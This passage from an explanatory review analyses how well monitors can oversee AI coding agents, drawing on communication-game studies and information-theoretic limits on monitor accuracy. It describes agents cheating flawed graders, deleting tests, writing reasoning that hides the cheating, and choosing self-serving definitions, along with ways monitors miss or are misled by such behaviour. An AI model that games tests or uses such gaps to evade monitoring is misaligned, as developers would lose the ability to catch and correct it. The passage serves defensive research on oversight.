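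Zeng and colleagues describe two other experiments, which had different results. Jones and colleagues (2026) had pairs name tangrams over 50 rounds and told both partners after each choice whether it was right. Pairs of models did become more accurate and more consistent in their wording, while pairs of a model and a person did poorly. So models can apparently settle on terms with each other if something outside the conversation tells them when they have failed. Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models the role of the overhearer in Schober and Clark's experiment, the role most like a monitor's. The models read transcripts of two people matching objects and tried to follow along. They were much less accurate than human overhearers had been and, unlike them, didn't improve from round to round.

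### Pairs with different information

In a matching task, the director knows the answer and the matcher has to find it. In other games, each partner has only part of the information both need, so neither can succeed alone. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) uses several of these games to test whether models benefit from more turns. In one, each player sees a different position from the same chess game, and together they must work out which came earlier. Each player had 128 tokens (word fragments) in total, split over two, four, eight or sixteen turns. More turns should never hurt, because the players can always send their two-turn messages in pieces.

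Allowing more turns didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o or two smaller models in most cases. All five did worse with more turns when one player had to pick out the picture the other was describing. The models tended to stop before checking their answer. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its sixteen turns on average in one of these games. People who played a similar game by voice were right 86–91% of the time and used about 60 words between them, although they had no word limit and faced more pictures.

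Eagerness to agree doesn't seem to explain this, since the Gemini models in the chess game accepted a partner's correct proposals far more often than incorrect ones. The main problem was too little checking. A monitor allowed sixteen questions may ask only three before giving its verdict, which limits what a developer can expect from letting it ask questions.

Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, studied what goes wrong in 400 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o working on four cooperative puzzles. The pairs succeeded in 60.5% of the conversations, ranging from 34% for describing tangrams to 80% for finding the differences between two versions of a scene. GPT-4o then listed the errors in every conversation, and the researchers sorted the 1,621 cases into three categories, each with two kinds of failure.

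| Category | Failure | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Misreading an image | 5.6% | An agent reports the wrong symbols on a grid |
| Perception | Spatial reasoning | 6.0% | An agent sends its partner into an obstacle shown on its own map |
| Adaptation | Tracking progress | 15.1% | An agent orders another move to the right soon after an obstacle blocked one |
| Adaptation | Using feedback | 21.2% | An agent resubmits a sequence that the game has already rejected |
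| Coordination | Verification | 34.7% | Both agents declare two grids identical although a tool reports a difference |
| Coordination | Grounding | 17.4% | An agent describes what is left to find as "some items near the towel" |

Verification errors were the most common failure, but they appeared more often in successful conversations (89%) than in unsuccessful ones (70%), perhaps because pairs that check more often also make more mistakes in checking. Failure to use feedback appeared in 78.5% of the unsuccessful conversations but only 21.5% of the successful ones. Unclear communication was also more common when pairs failed (63% against 42%). GPT-4o was both the player and the judge, so it may have overlooked errors it tends to make itself.

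GPT-4o thus had more trouble with checking, and with using what it heard, than with speaking. A prompt that warned against all six kinds of failure raised success to 70.5%. In the case of the two grids, the agents agreed with each other and blamed the tool, although the tool was right. This is a particular concern for monitoring, because if a monitor and an agent can persuade each other of the same mistake, their agreement is weaker evidence for a developer than the tool's output.

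Success also depends on what the partners are allowed to say. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, had two models place objects in bins according to rules that were divided between them. Their best players were versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained for the game, with a program that filtered out moves inconsistent with the rules they knew. Pairs in which both models could ask questions and volunteer information succeeded in 89% of games. If one of the two could ask questions but share information only when asked, success fell to 79%, and if one could only volunteer information, it fell to 67%. When one model could only volunteer information and the other could only ask and answer, success fell to 41%, because the first model could not request what it needed.

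Volunteering information was harder for the models than asking for it. Without the filter, 79% of what the tell-only models volunteered was redundant, because they had to guess what their partner already knew. An agent that explains itself to a monitor unprompted would face the same problem, which is a reason to let the monitor ask questions.

The 41% figure shouldn't be applied directly to monitoring. Both players in the puzzle have to act, so both need information, whereas an agent can do its job without learning anything from its monitor. Success rates in this game can also be misleading, because pairs with no communication reached 94% by trial and error, and human partners found those models the most confusing to play with.

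### Where information gets lost

When a pair fails, the message may have been incomplete, or the receiver may have misused a complete one. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate three requirements. *Sufficiency* means that the form of the message can carry the information needed, *selection* means that the sender picks out the relevant part, and *utilisation* means that the receiver uses it correctly.

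In their example for sufficiency, a customer orders a connector, which comes in two equally likely types. One agent knows which type the customer ordered and the other knows which type arrived. If they tell each other the types, they both know whether the right one arrived. If each reports only how likely a match is, both say 50%, whichever type they saw.

Chu and Shen measure this loss as the increase in the lowest achievable prediction error when a predictor has the agents' reports instead of their private evidence. Let *Y* be the outcome to predict, *S* the information that all agents share, *U* all their private evidence and *P* the probabilities they would report if each reasoned perfectly. Let *R*(·) be the lowest expected prediction error, in logarithmic units, achievable with *S* and the information in brackets. The loss is then *R*(*P*) − *R*(*U*), which equals *I*(*Y*; *U* | *S*,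 *P*), the information about the outcome that the evidence still holds once the reports are known. In the connector example, *R*(*U*) is zero and *R*(*P*) is log 2, so the reports contain none of the evidence's information about the outcome. In a harder version that also included capacities and temperatures, combining the reports gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the specifications got all 60 right.

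Suspicion scores can fail in the same way. Suppose two monitors each read half of a large change. One sees that the agent deleted a test, and the other sees that no remaining test covers the same behaviour. Each finding looks ordinary by itself, so the monitors may both report low scores, and no way of combining those scores would reveal the problem. The assumption of evidence then fails because the monitors together had all the evidence, but their scores didn't pass it on to whoever combines the reports.

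A plain "approve" or "block" carries even less information than a score. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a task in which two agents hold alternate clues in a sequence. If the first clue outweighs the second, agents that name only their preferred action keep repeating what the first clue suggests. With three clues weighted 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the last two should overturn the first in a quarter of cases, but they never do. Exact probabilities avoid this problem because each one encodes all the clues so far. In maze tests, however, the probabilities that language models stated were often no more useful than actions alone until the researchers corrected them for bias.

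To study selection, Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a manual with a yes-or-no entry for each code. If the manual holder doesn't know the code, it has to send something like the whole manual. If the other agent asks first, the question takes only six bits for a manual with 64 entries, and the answer takes one. With a limit of 64 tokens, two Qwen3.5 models answered all 100 cases when the question came first and 74 when it didn't. This advantage disappeared when a program compressed the manual to fit within the limit. Asking first also helps only if the message includes the code, which a small Gemma 4 model left out in 32 of 50 exchanges.

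Utilisation is closest to a monitor's situation, since a monitor often gets the whole transcript. The larger Qwen model received a complete compressed manual of 1,024 entries but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. With eight times as much room for reasoning, it answered all 25. In this case the model had trouble using the information it received, and more computation fixed the problem. This gives some hope that more computation would also help a monitor understand a transcript, although looking up an entry depends more on careful searching than on expertise.

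Understanding a partner can also require working out what they meant. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) distinguishes a *literal* listener, which takes a message at face value, from a *pragmatic* one, which infers what the speaker probably intended from what the speaker could see. In the paper's game, three directors each see one side of a block structure and tell a builder how to reproduce it. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and, as directors only, versions of Qwen3.5-9B. A single builder that saw all three sides finished about 92% of the structure, although it received a list of three valid moves at each step. When the directors had to convey what they saw, teams typically added only 6 to 8 percentage points to a partly built structure in 20 turns.

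With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, telling the builder to listen pragmatically raised progress from 5.8 to 8.7 points. With GPT-5.4-mini directing the same builder, the instruction made almost no difference (7.9 against 8.4). VanderHoeven and colleagues infer that the stronger model's directions are already clear enough for a listener that takes them literally. That would be encouraging for weak monitors, but the differences are small relative to their uncertainty, and the directors' goal was to help the builder understand.

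They also found that wordy instructions made the weaker builder fail more often, while the stronger one coped well. Neither could make up for irrelevant instructions. When an instruction was false, the stronger builder found a legal move more often, but the move was no more likely to be correct. So even a capable monitor needs the files as well as the agent's summary, because it can't recover a fact that the summary misstates.

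### Partners of unequal ability

In most of these games, the partners are equally capable and each lacks information that the other has. A trusted monitor, by contrast, may have all the agent's files but be unable to understand them. The players also share a goal, while an untrusted model may not share its monitor's goal. Some of the models tested are old, but this matters less for the monitor, because trusted models tend to be weaker.

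*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) is among the few studies that varied the capability gap between partners. Two models received copies of the same maze, each with different squares hidden, and had to agree on every move. Almost all of the 32 models tested did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both maps. This counts against the assumption of transfer, since a monitor's score when working alone may overstate how well it works with a partner.

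In one game between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same either way, so nothing alerted the agents to the mistake. Although both were the same model, they didn't share a convention for coordinates, which either could have stated in one sentence.

When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair did better if o3 spoke first, scoring 0.77 rather than 0.62 on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means no net progress. When o3 spoke first, it defined its coordinates, said where the start was and asked for the squares it was missing. When it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's looser style and stopped trying to establish the whole map. Although o3 could always veto a bad move, the pair still did worse than two copies of o3.

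A single opening message from o3 considerably improved the results of two weaker models, even when another weak model then took o3's place. The message couldn't have given away the solution, because o3 had seen only half the map. The longer two weak models had already been talking, the less it helped to bring in o3. Some mixed pairs did worse than either model did when paired with a copy of itself, so a stronger partner doesn't always improve a weaker model's results.

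A monitor usually comes in after the agent and the user have settled on what their terms mean. These results suggest that a developer could help the monitor by having the agent begin each task with definitions, such as which tests are in scope and what counts as converting a test. The monitor could then compare the final changes with those definitions. With an honest agent, this should make shared meaning more likely with little extra work. An agent with other aims could choose definitions that suit it, so the user would have to approve them before the work began.

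## How much a monitor can learn from what it is shown

Suppose the agent in the coding example has defined its terms, and the monitor still approves the change with the deleted test. Perhaps nothing the monitor read distinguished this change from an honest one. In that case, no other monitor would have done better, and the developer has to show the monitor more, such as the changed files. Or perhaps there was a sign of the deletion and the monitor did not use it. Then extra material may not help, and the developer needs a better monitor or better instructions.

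Researchers can't tell from a single miss which explanation is right, but over many cases they can use information theory to distinguish between the explanations if they know what the input contains.

### The best any monitor could do

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, works out how well the best possible reader could do with a given input. Imagine two piles of transcripts, one from sessions in which the agent misbehaved and one from sessions in which it didn't. Any monitor divides all possible transcripts into those it would flag and those it would pass. If its detection rate is *d* and its false alarm rate is *f*, its *balanced accuracy* (BA) is the average of its success on the two piles:

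BA = ½[*d* + (1 − *f*)] = ½ + ½(*d* − *f*)

A monitor that guesses at random scores ½, and so does one that flags everything.

The *total variation distance* (TV) between the piles is the largest value of *d* − *f* that any division of the transcripts could produce. It is 0 if every transcript is equally common in both piles, and 1 if no transcript appears in both. Since no monitor can have a larger *d* − *f* than the largest possible one, it follows that

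BA ≤ ½ + ½TV

A monitor can't beat this limit by deciding partly at random, because its score would be an average of the scores of fixed rules. The rule that reaches the limit flags every transcript that is more common in the bad pile than in the good one.

If the monitor reads only the agent's closing summary, and the agent is equally likely to write that the tests are converted whether or not it has deleted one, TV is 0 and the monitor can only guess. If the monitor reads the changed files, and honest sessions rarely delete tests, TV is close to 1. The formula has no term for the monitor's ability, so when TV is 0, even an arbitrarily strong judge would be guessing. Xu applies this to research on scalable oversight, which often tries to strengthen a weak overseer without changing the evidence it sees.

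Balanced accuracy gives good and bad cases equal weight, although bad ones are usually rare. But the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, *d* − *f*, can't exceed TV no matter how rare bad cases are. If TV is 0.4, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 5% can catch at most 45% of the bad cases.

### Where a monitor loses accuracy

Most monitors fall short of this limit. Xu divides the gap between a monitor's balanced accuracy and a perfect score into three parts. The *irreducible* part is the accuracy that no reader of the monitor's input could reach. The *knowledge* part is the accuracy that a reader could reach only by knowing something the monitor doesn't. The *utilisation* part is the accuracy that the monitor loses by failing to apply what it knows.

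To separate the last two, Xu considers only the rules that a monitor with a given stock of knowledge could apply. If TV<sub>H</sub> is the largest *d* − *f* among those rules, then

1 − BA = (½ − ½TV) + ½(TV − TV<sub>H</sub>) + (½ + ½TV<sub>H</sub> − BA)

Suppose that TV is 0.4, that the monitor's knowledge lets it use only 0.2 of that 0.4, and that its balanced accuracy is 0.55. This is 0.45 short of a perfect score, a gap made up of 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05. The detection and false alarm rates below are one combination that would give these figures.

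| Reader | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reader with complete evidence | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | |
| The best possible reader of this input | 50% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.30 (irreducible) |
| The best reader with this monitor's knowledge | 40% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.10 (knowledge) |
| This monitor | 35% | 25% | 0.55 | 0.05 (utilisation) |

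In this example, the developer could gain at most 5 points by getting the monitor to apply the knowledge it already has, and 10 more by teaching it about the project. Any further improvement would require different evidence. In the case of the deleted test, the monitor lacks knowledge if it has no information on whether another test covers the same behaviour, and it has a utilisation problem if it has the list of tests but never checks it.

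### An experiment with a known limit

Nobody can calculate TV for real coding sessions, so Xu built artificial cases in which it is known exactly. A user asks an assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address. The assistant gives either the user's detail or, because of a fault, another customer's. Xu drew both values from a pool of four interchangeable ones and tossed a coin to decide which belonged to the user. The transcript therefore looks the same whether the assistant answered correctly or leaked another customer's detail, and TV is 0. To raise TV, Xu replaced some of the leaked values with ones of the wrong kind, so that the assistant might give a blood type as a delivery address. TV then equals the share of leaked values that were replaced.

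Nine language models acted as monitors. When TV was 0, they all scored about 50%, the best possible result. When TV was 1, a 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the right pool scored 100%, but the models averaged only 60.9%, and the best reached 70%.

Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the detail requested. This raised the mean from 58.9% to 83.8% on the seven models that Xu tested both ways, closing 61% of the gap. With TV at 0, the same instruction made no real difference (50.3% before and 49.2% after). A gain there would have meant the cases contained an unintended clue.

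The models presumably knew that a blood type isn't an address, so their loss when TV was 1 came from utilisation. Another version of the test isolates knowledge. In that version, the leaked value was always one particular member of the right pool, so TV was again 1, but only someone who knew which value Xu had chosen could spot the leak. The models scored 49.8%.

The subtitle of Xu's paper attributes what monitors miss to something other than capability, but the evidence for this is incomplete. The nine models tested ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 and were not the newest. Their results were not ordered by capability, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Capability may also explain some of the 16 points that remained after the extra instruction. The models also had to give their verdict within 40 tokens, which left them almost no room to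 reason.

The original instruction was also vague, because it asked the monitor whether a session was "safe to release" without explaining that a value of the wrong kind was a sign of a leak. A monitor that noticed the blood type may have taken it for a harmless mistake. In that case, part of the problem was that the monitor and the researcher understood "safe" differently. A monitor could misjudge the deleted test in the same way if a developer asks only whether a change is safe to merge.

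Outside artificial cases, a developer can still find a minimum for TV. If any method reaches a balanced accuracy of 80% on a set of transcripts, TV for that set must be at least 0.6, so a monitor that scores 60% is missing information in the transcripts. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared methods in this way on nine tasks that involve monitoring a model's reasoning. On six of them, simple methods, such as classifiers based on word counts, beat monitors built from language models. However, the simple methods were trained on examples of each task, so the monitors may have lacked relevant knowledge rather than failed to use it.

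### Evidence that a single transcript can't contain

Some kinds of misbehaviour are differences in how an agent behaves in two situations, such as working less hard when it thinks nobody is watching. A transcript of one session shows the agent's behaviour in only one of those situations. Xu's leaks are similar, because the question is whether the assistant's answer would have changed if another customer's data had been different.

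Xu tested whether monitors could make up for the missing information. Some monitors saw a single transcript, others also saw a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed, and a third group had the user's true record. Xu tested each arrangement with and without a rule for comparing the two values. Monitors with the rule but no second run had to imagine one. The table gives the monitors' balanced accuracy.

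| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true record (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining a second run did not help the models. The value they imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, mostly because they repeated the value they had already seen. Real evidence without the rule helped only a little, and one model scored 49% even though it was shown the true record. A developer who adds evidence should therefore also tell the monitor how to use it.

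In coding, a program can often easily list the tests before and after a change, and a rule can require the monitor to account for every test name missing from the second list. The monitor then doesn't have to notice one deletion among thousands of lines, although it still has to judge whether the deletion matters.

The same method worked less reliably for another kind of misbehaviour, in which a model agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses. A second run with the opposite opinion and a comparison rule gave an average of 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties on leaks but no better than chance here. This counts against the assumption of transfer, since a developer who had tested this monitor only on leaks would have greatly overestimated how well it detects this other misbehaviour.

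Xu also let the models answer that they couldn't verify a case. With TV at 0 this was always the right answer, but they chose it only 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks instead, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean sessions. So a monitor may approve a case even when it has no evidence to judge it by, which weakens the assumption of silence.

### What written reasoning can add

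An agent's chain of thought is one way to give a monitor more evidence. To measure how much it adds, researchers use *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about an outcome *Y* is its *entropy*, *H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) ln *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the probability of each possible value. The mutual information between *Y* and some text *Z* is then

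*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*)

where *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading *Z*. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If reading the text always moves the probability from 50% to either 60% or 40%, the text provides about 0.02 nats. Chu and Shen's measure of what agents' reports leave out is a quantity of the same kind.

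Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, apply this to monitors that read the task *X* and the reasoning *Z*, and try to predict a property *Y* of the output, such as whether some code cheats on its tests. They compare an ideal monitor that reads both with an ideal monitor that reads only the task. If δ is the accuracy gained from the reasoning, they prove that

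0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

Here *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is how much information the reasoning adds about the property for someone who already knows the task. If this is 0.02 nats, the reasoning can raise the monitor's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. In the example above, it raises accuracy by 10 points, from 50% to 60%. For a yes-or-no property, the limit is informative only below 0.125 nats, because a monitor that reads only the task is already right at least half the time and so can't gain more than 50 points.

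Reasoning can also shape an output without revealing the property that the monitor is looking for. If *O* is the output, and *Y* depends only on the output and the task, then

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*)

The left side is everything the reasoning reveals about the output, but only the first term on the right concerns the property. An agent might reason at length about which library to use and how to name its functions, and never mention the test. A monitor could then predict most of the change from the reasoning, but not the deletion. So even if a developer shows that a model's reasoning determines its output, the monitor may learn nothing useful from that reasoning.

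### Information that a monitor can use

Mutual information describes what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an intercepted message in code. A reader with unlimited computing power could decode it and learn the opponent's plans, but a reader who can't decode it learns almost nothing.

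They therefore define information relative to a set *V* of prediction methods that the reader could apply:

*I*<sub>V</sub>(*Z* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *Z*)

*H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) is the lowest average error, in logarithmic units, that any method in *V* can achieve in predicting *Y* without seeing the text, and *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *Z*) is the lowest it can achieve with the text. If *V* contains every possible method, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller *V*, processing the text can increase the usable information. For example, decoding the message doesn't increase its mutual information with the plans, but it lets an ordinary reader use the information the message already contained.

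This explains how an agent's reasoning can help a monitor that already has the code. The code may contain every sign of the problem, but a sentence in which the agent decides to drop a test is much easier to use. Anwar and colleagues offer this as one reason monitors that read reasoning sometimes outperform those that read only outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that saw everything a model had written generally did best in its tests.

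Under this definition, usable information is never negative because the reader can always ignore the text, but real monitors don't always ignore what they should. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), weaker judges accepted wrong answers more often when they could also read the reasoning behind them. Stronger judges were more selective and sometimes became more accurate. The same text can therefore help a strong overseer and mislead a weak one. The agent's prose similarly made Anthropic's monitor worse.

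### Two sources of error in reading reasoning

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning has to, at least implicitly, predict what the agent will do and judge whether that would be wrong. Anwar and colleagues call the error in the prediction the *information gap* and the error in the judgement the *elicitation error*. For example, an agent might write "I'll handle the flaky test separately" when it is about to delete the test. A monitor that doesn't predict the deletion has an information gap, while one that predicts it but classifies it as routine tidying has an elicitation error.

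They measure both with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL), which is how much worse a set of predicted probabilities does, in logarithmic units, than the true ones would. Let π be the true probabilities of the agent's possible outputs after this reasoning, and *q* the monitor's estimate of them. Let *g* be the correct judgement of a given output, and *v* the monitor's judgement. The monitor's total error ε then satisfies

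ε ≤ average KL(π ‖ *q*) + average KL(*g* ‖ *v*)

where the first term is the information gap and the second is the elicitation error. They also prove that the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below that of an ideal monitor with the same input.

Because of the square root, small errors can greatly reduce the monitor's accuracy. If each term is 0.01 nats, ε can be as large as 0.02, and the monitor may lose up to √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points, of accuracy. Losses close to this limit can occur in practice. Suppose that the reasoning makes it 60% likely that the agent has cheated, and the monitor puts the chance just below 50%. Its error is only about 0.02 nats, but it approves the work where an ideal monitor would object, so in cases like this it is right 40% of the time instead of 60%.

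This is close to the worst case, because here a small error reverses the verdict. If the true chance were 95%, an error of the same size would leave the verdict unchanged. This is another reason to keep the monitor's probabilities as well as its verdicts, since a change with a 49% estimated chance of being bad could then go to a person.

A monitor identical to the overseen model would have no information gap, because its predictions of what the model will do next would be the model's own probabilities. Only the elicitation error would remain. But a copy, as used in untrusted monitoring, is no more trustworthy than the original, and a weaker model that developers do trust may be worse at predicting what a given piece of reasoning leads to.

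The copy's advantage may be smaller in practice. The result assumes that the copy expects the same outputs the original would produce, but a copy with a monitor's instructions is reading someone else's work and may expect something different. The elicitation error also covers any failure after the copy has understood, including a wrong verdict from a copy that shares the original's aims.

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem at present, because they think current models have little ability to reason in ways that other models can't follow. If they are right, that helps trusted monitoring, because a developer can reduce this error with clearer instructions, more computation or a more capable monitor. Reducing the information gap requires a monitor that predicts the agent better, for instance one trained on examples of the agent's reasoning and the outputs that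 followed. How much the gap can be reduced depends partly on how the two models encode the same task. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that information encoded in a complicated way may be of little use to a simple reader.

### Training a model to write informative reasoning

Developers can also change how the agent is trained. Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding a model when its reasoning makes its output more predictable. The model attempts each task 16 times. The reward compares how probable an output is given the reasoning from the same attempt with how probable it is, on average, given the reasoning from all 16. Generic reasoning that could have preceded any of the outputs gets little reward. The method doesn't require labelled examples of misbehaviour.

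The experiments covered programming problems, hard mathematics questions and translating mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean. In each setting, a flawed grader also accepted certain kinds of cheating. The agents and monitors were small Qwen models. When training rewarded agents for satisfying both the grader and the monitor, the monitor ended up right in 28%, 6% and 1% of cases, respectively. Adding the reward for informative reasoning raised these figures to 89%, 94% and 51%.

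These figures largely reflect how often the agent cheated, so they overstate how much more the monitor could see. With the extra reward, cheating fell from 72% to 12% of cases in programming, from 97% to 1% in mathematics and from 98% to 26% in Lean. A monitor that never raised an alarm would therefore have been correct in about 88%, 99% and 74% of cases, matching or beating the real monitor. Less cheating is valuable in itself, but it doesn't show that the monitor got better at recognising the cheating that remained. Balanced accuracy would have shown whether it did, because a monitor that never raises an alarm scores only 50% on that measure.

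GPT-5.4-mini scored how completely the reasoning covered the steps to the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding the reward to training on the grader and monitor raised the score from 1.7 to 2.6 in programming and from 1.0 to 2.5 in Lean, but hardly changed it in mathematics. So the reward probably made some of the reasoning more informative. However, the reward depends on how well the model can predict its own output, and a weaker monitor may not be able to make the same prediction. Anwar and colleagues suggest using the monitor's predictions instead, although they expect this to be harder to train.

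### What a narrow question leaves out

In Xu's experiment, monitors improved greatly once they knew what to look for. But developers can't list every possible problem, and a specific instruction may draw a monitor's attention away from the problems they omit. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each mentioned a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When Shin asked for all clinically significant findings, four models reported the second finding almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini mentioned the second finding in 8% and 9% of their answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in about half.

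The models could recognise these findings, since they reported them when asked openly. They also gave a proper work-up of the nodule in 91% of cases, so a test that scored only the work-up would have rated them highly. A model that discusses only the nodule is arguably following its instructions, but Shin replies that people miss unexpected things for the same reason, as when viewers told to count basketball passes overlook a person in a gorilla suit. The missing warning matters more to a developer than the reason the model left it out.

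More capable models didn't always do better. In a smaller test with 24 of the descriptions, GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding when asked about the nodule, although only nine of its answers were usable for this comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and the rate was still 96% when Shin forbade it to mention anything else. Whether a monitor reports more than it was asked about may therefore depend on how its developer trained it, and developers could test for this directly.

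Shin also had GPT-4o-mini write a report on the nodule, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the report and the original description and look for anything critical that the report had omitted. GPT-4o-mini had left out the dangerous finding in all 24 cases, and Claude found it each time. The improvement probably came from asking an open question rather than from using a stronger model, because GPT-4o-mini had also reported nearly all such findings when asked one.

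With only 24 cases tested, the second reader could still miss about one finding in ten. These findings were also easy to recognise once a model looked for them. Judging whether a deleted test matters is harder, and an open instruction can't supply the knowledge of the project that this requires. The second reader also raised false alerts on three of 24 descriptions with no dangerous second finding. It disputed the advice about the nodule in one and pointed out harmless omissions in the other two, but didn't invent an emergency in any of them.

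Xu's experiments show that a monitor can raise far more false alarms when it looks everywhere. In one experiment, a leak could appear either in the detail the user had requested or in a passing remark. Monitors that compared only the requested detail across two runs caught 99.7% of the leaks in that detail but 1.4% of those in the remark, and flagged 0.9% of clean sessions. Monitors that looked for any difference between the runs caught 90.4% of the leaks in the remark but flagged 75.7% of clean sessions, because a model words its answers differently each time.

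Xu derives a general formula for this trade-off. Suppose a leak is equally likely to appear in any of ten parts of an answer, and each part differs between runs for harmless reasons 10% of the time. A monitor that compares all ten parts catches every leak, but it also flags 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%, of clean answers, so its balanced accuracy is 67%. If the answer has thirty parts, the monitor still does best by comparing about ten, and its balanced accuracy falls to 56%. Longer answers therefore make this kind of monitoring harder even if nothing else changes. The monitor does better when it compares things that rarely change for harmless reasons, such as the names of the tests rather than the wording of the code.

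A developer can combine the two approaches by using narrow checks for known problems and an open-ended reader for everything else. The open-ended reader will produce most of the false alarms. If 2% of sessions are bad and it flags good ones as often as Shin's second reader did, about one in seven of its alarms would be correct, even if it caught every bad session. The developer might therefore reserve the open-ended reader for changes that could do serious damage, where people have more reason to check every alarm.

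## When two models represent the same task differently

A monitor can read every line of a code change and still misjudge it by grouping it with the wrong kind of change. An experienced programmer who sees a deleted test may think of other changes that left part of a program unchecked, while a beginner may think of other deletions, most of which only removed old code.

Two models can represent the same task differently. A model's *representation* of a task is the internal form in which it encodes inputs, and it determines which inputs the model treats as alike. A monitor that sorts changes differently from the agent will find it harder to predict what the agent does next, so a difference in representation is one source of the information gap between them.

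Researchers compare two models' representations by looking at the distances between inputs in each model. They can't compare the representations number by number, because one model may encode a change as 2,000 numbers and another as 8,000, and the tenth number in one list need not correspond to the tenth in the other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function *f* that assigns a list of numbers to each input. The inner product ⟨*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>)⟩ then measures how similar two inputs are for that model. Two models are aligned to the extent that these measurements agree across many pairs of inputs.

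### An example with three code changes

Suppose an agent makes three changes to a project's tests. Change A deletes a test. Change B loosens a test's tolerance so far that the test can no longer fail. Change C updates the expected value in a test because the user asked for a different result. The strong model represents A and B as similar because both leave something unchecked, while the weak model represents B and C as similar because both alter one number in a test file.

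| Pair of changes | Distance for the strong model | Distance for the weak model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 5 |
| A and C | 4 | 4 |
| B and C | 5 | 1 |

Each column averages 10/3. To get the correlation, we multiply the two models' deviations from that average for each pair, add up the products, and divide by the sum of squared deviations, which is 78/9 for both models:

*r* = (−35/9 + 4/9 − 35/9) / (78/9) = −66/78 ≈ −0.85

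A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of distances rise and fall together perfectly, so these models are close to opposites. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) correlates the ranks of the distances instead of the distances, which gives −1 here. Another common measure compares each item's nearest neighbours in the two models. In this example they never match. The change nearest to A is B for the strong model and C for the weak model, and the nearest neighbours of B and C also differ.

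Suppose the developer gives both models A as an example of a harmful change and C as an example of a harmless one, then asks about B. The strong model flags B because it represents B as much closer to A, while the weak model lets B pass because it represents B as much closer to C. If the developer then adds B to the harmful examples, the weak model may catch B but also start flagging ordinary updates like C, because it has trouble telling B and C apart.

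A real study would need far more than three distances, and a model's verdict depends on more than its nearest example. A low correlation suggests that one model may learn something different from examples a developer chose with the other in mind, but it doesn't show which model is right.

### Different words, coarser concepts and missing concepts

If two models have the same concept but express it differently, as the two copies of Grok 3 did with coordinates, a definition is enough to fix the mismatch. A model may also have a concept without having a word for it. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be accurately predicted from the program's activations.

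A definition helps less when the weaker model's concepts are coarser. If a monitor has one concept, "edited a test", where the agent distinguishes loosening a test from updating it, then an honest report in the monitor's terms is true of both B and C. Even if the monitor interprets the report correctly, it can't tell the harmful change from the harmless one. Instead of a definition, the developer could give the monitor a procedure, such as checking whether each edited test can still fail.

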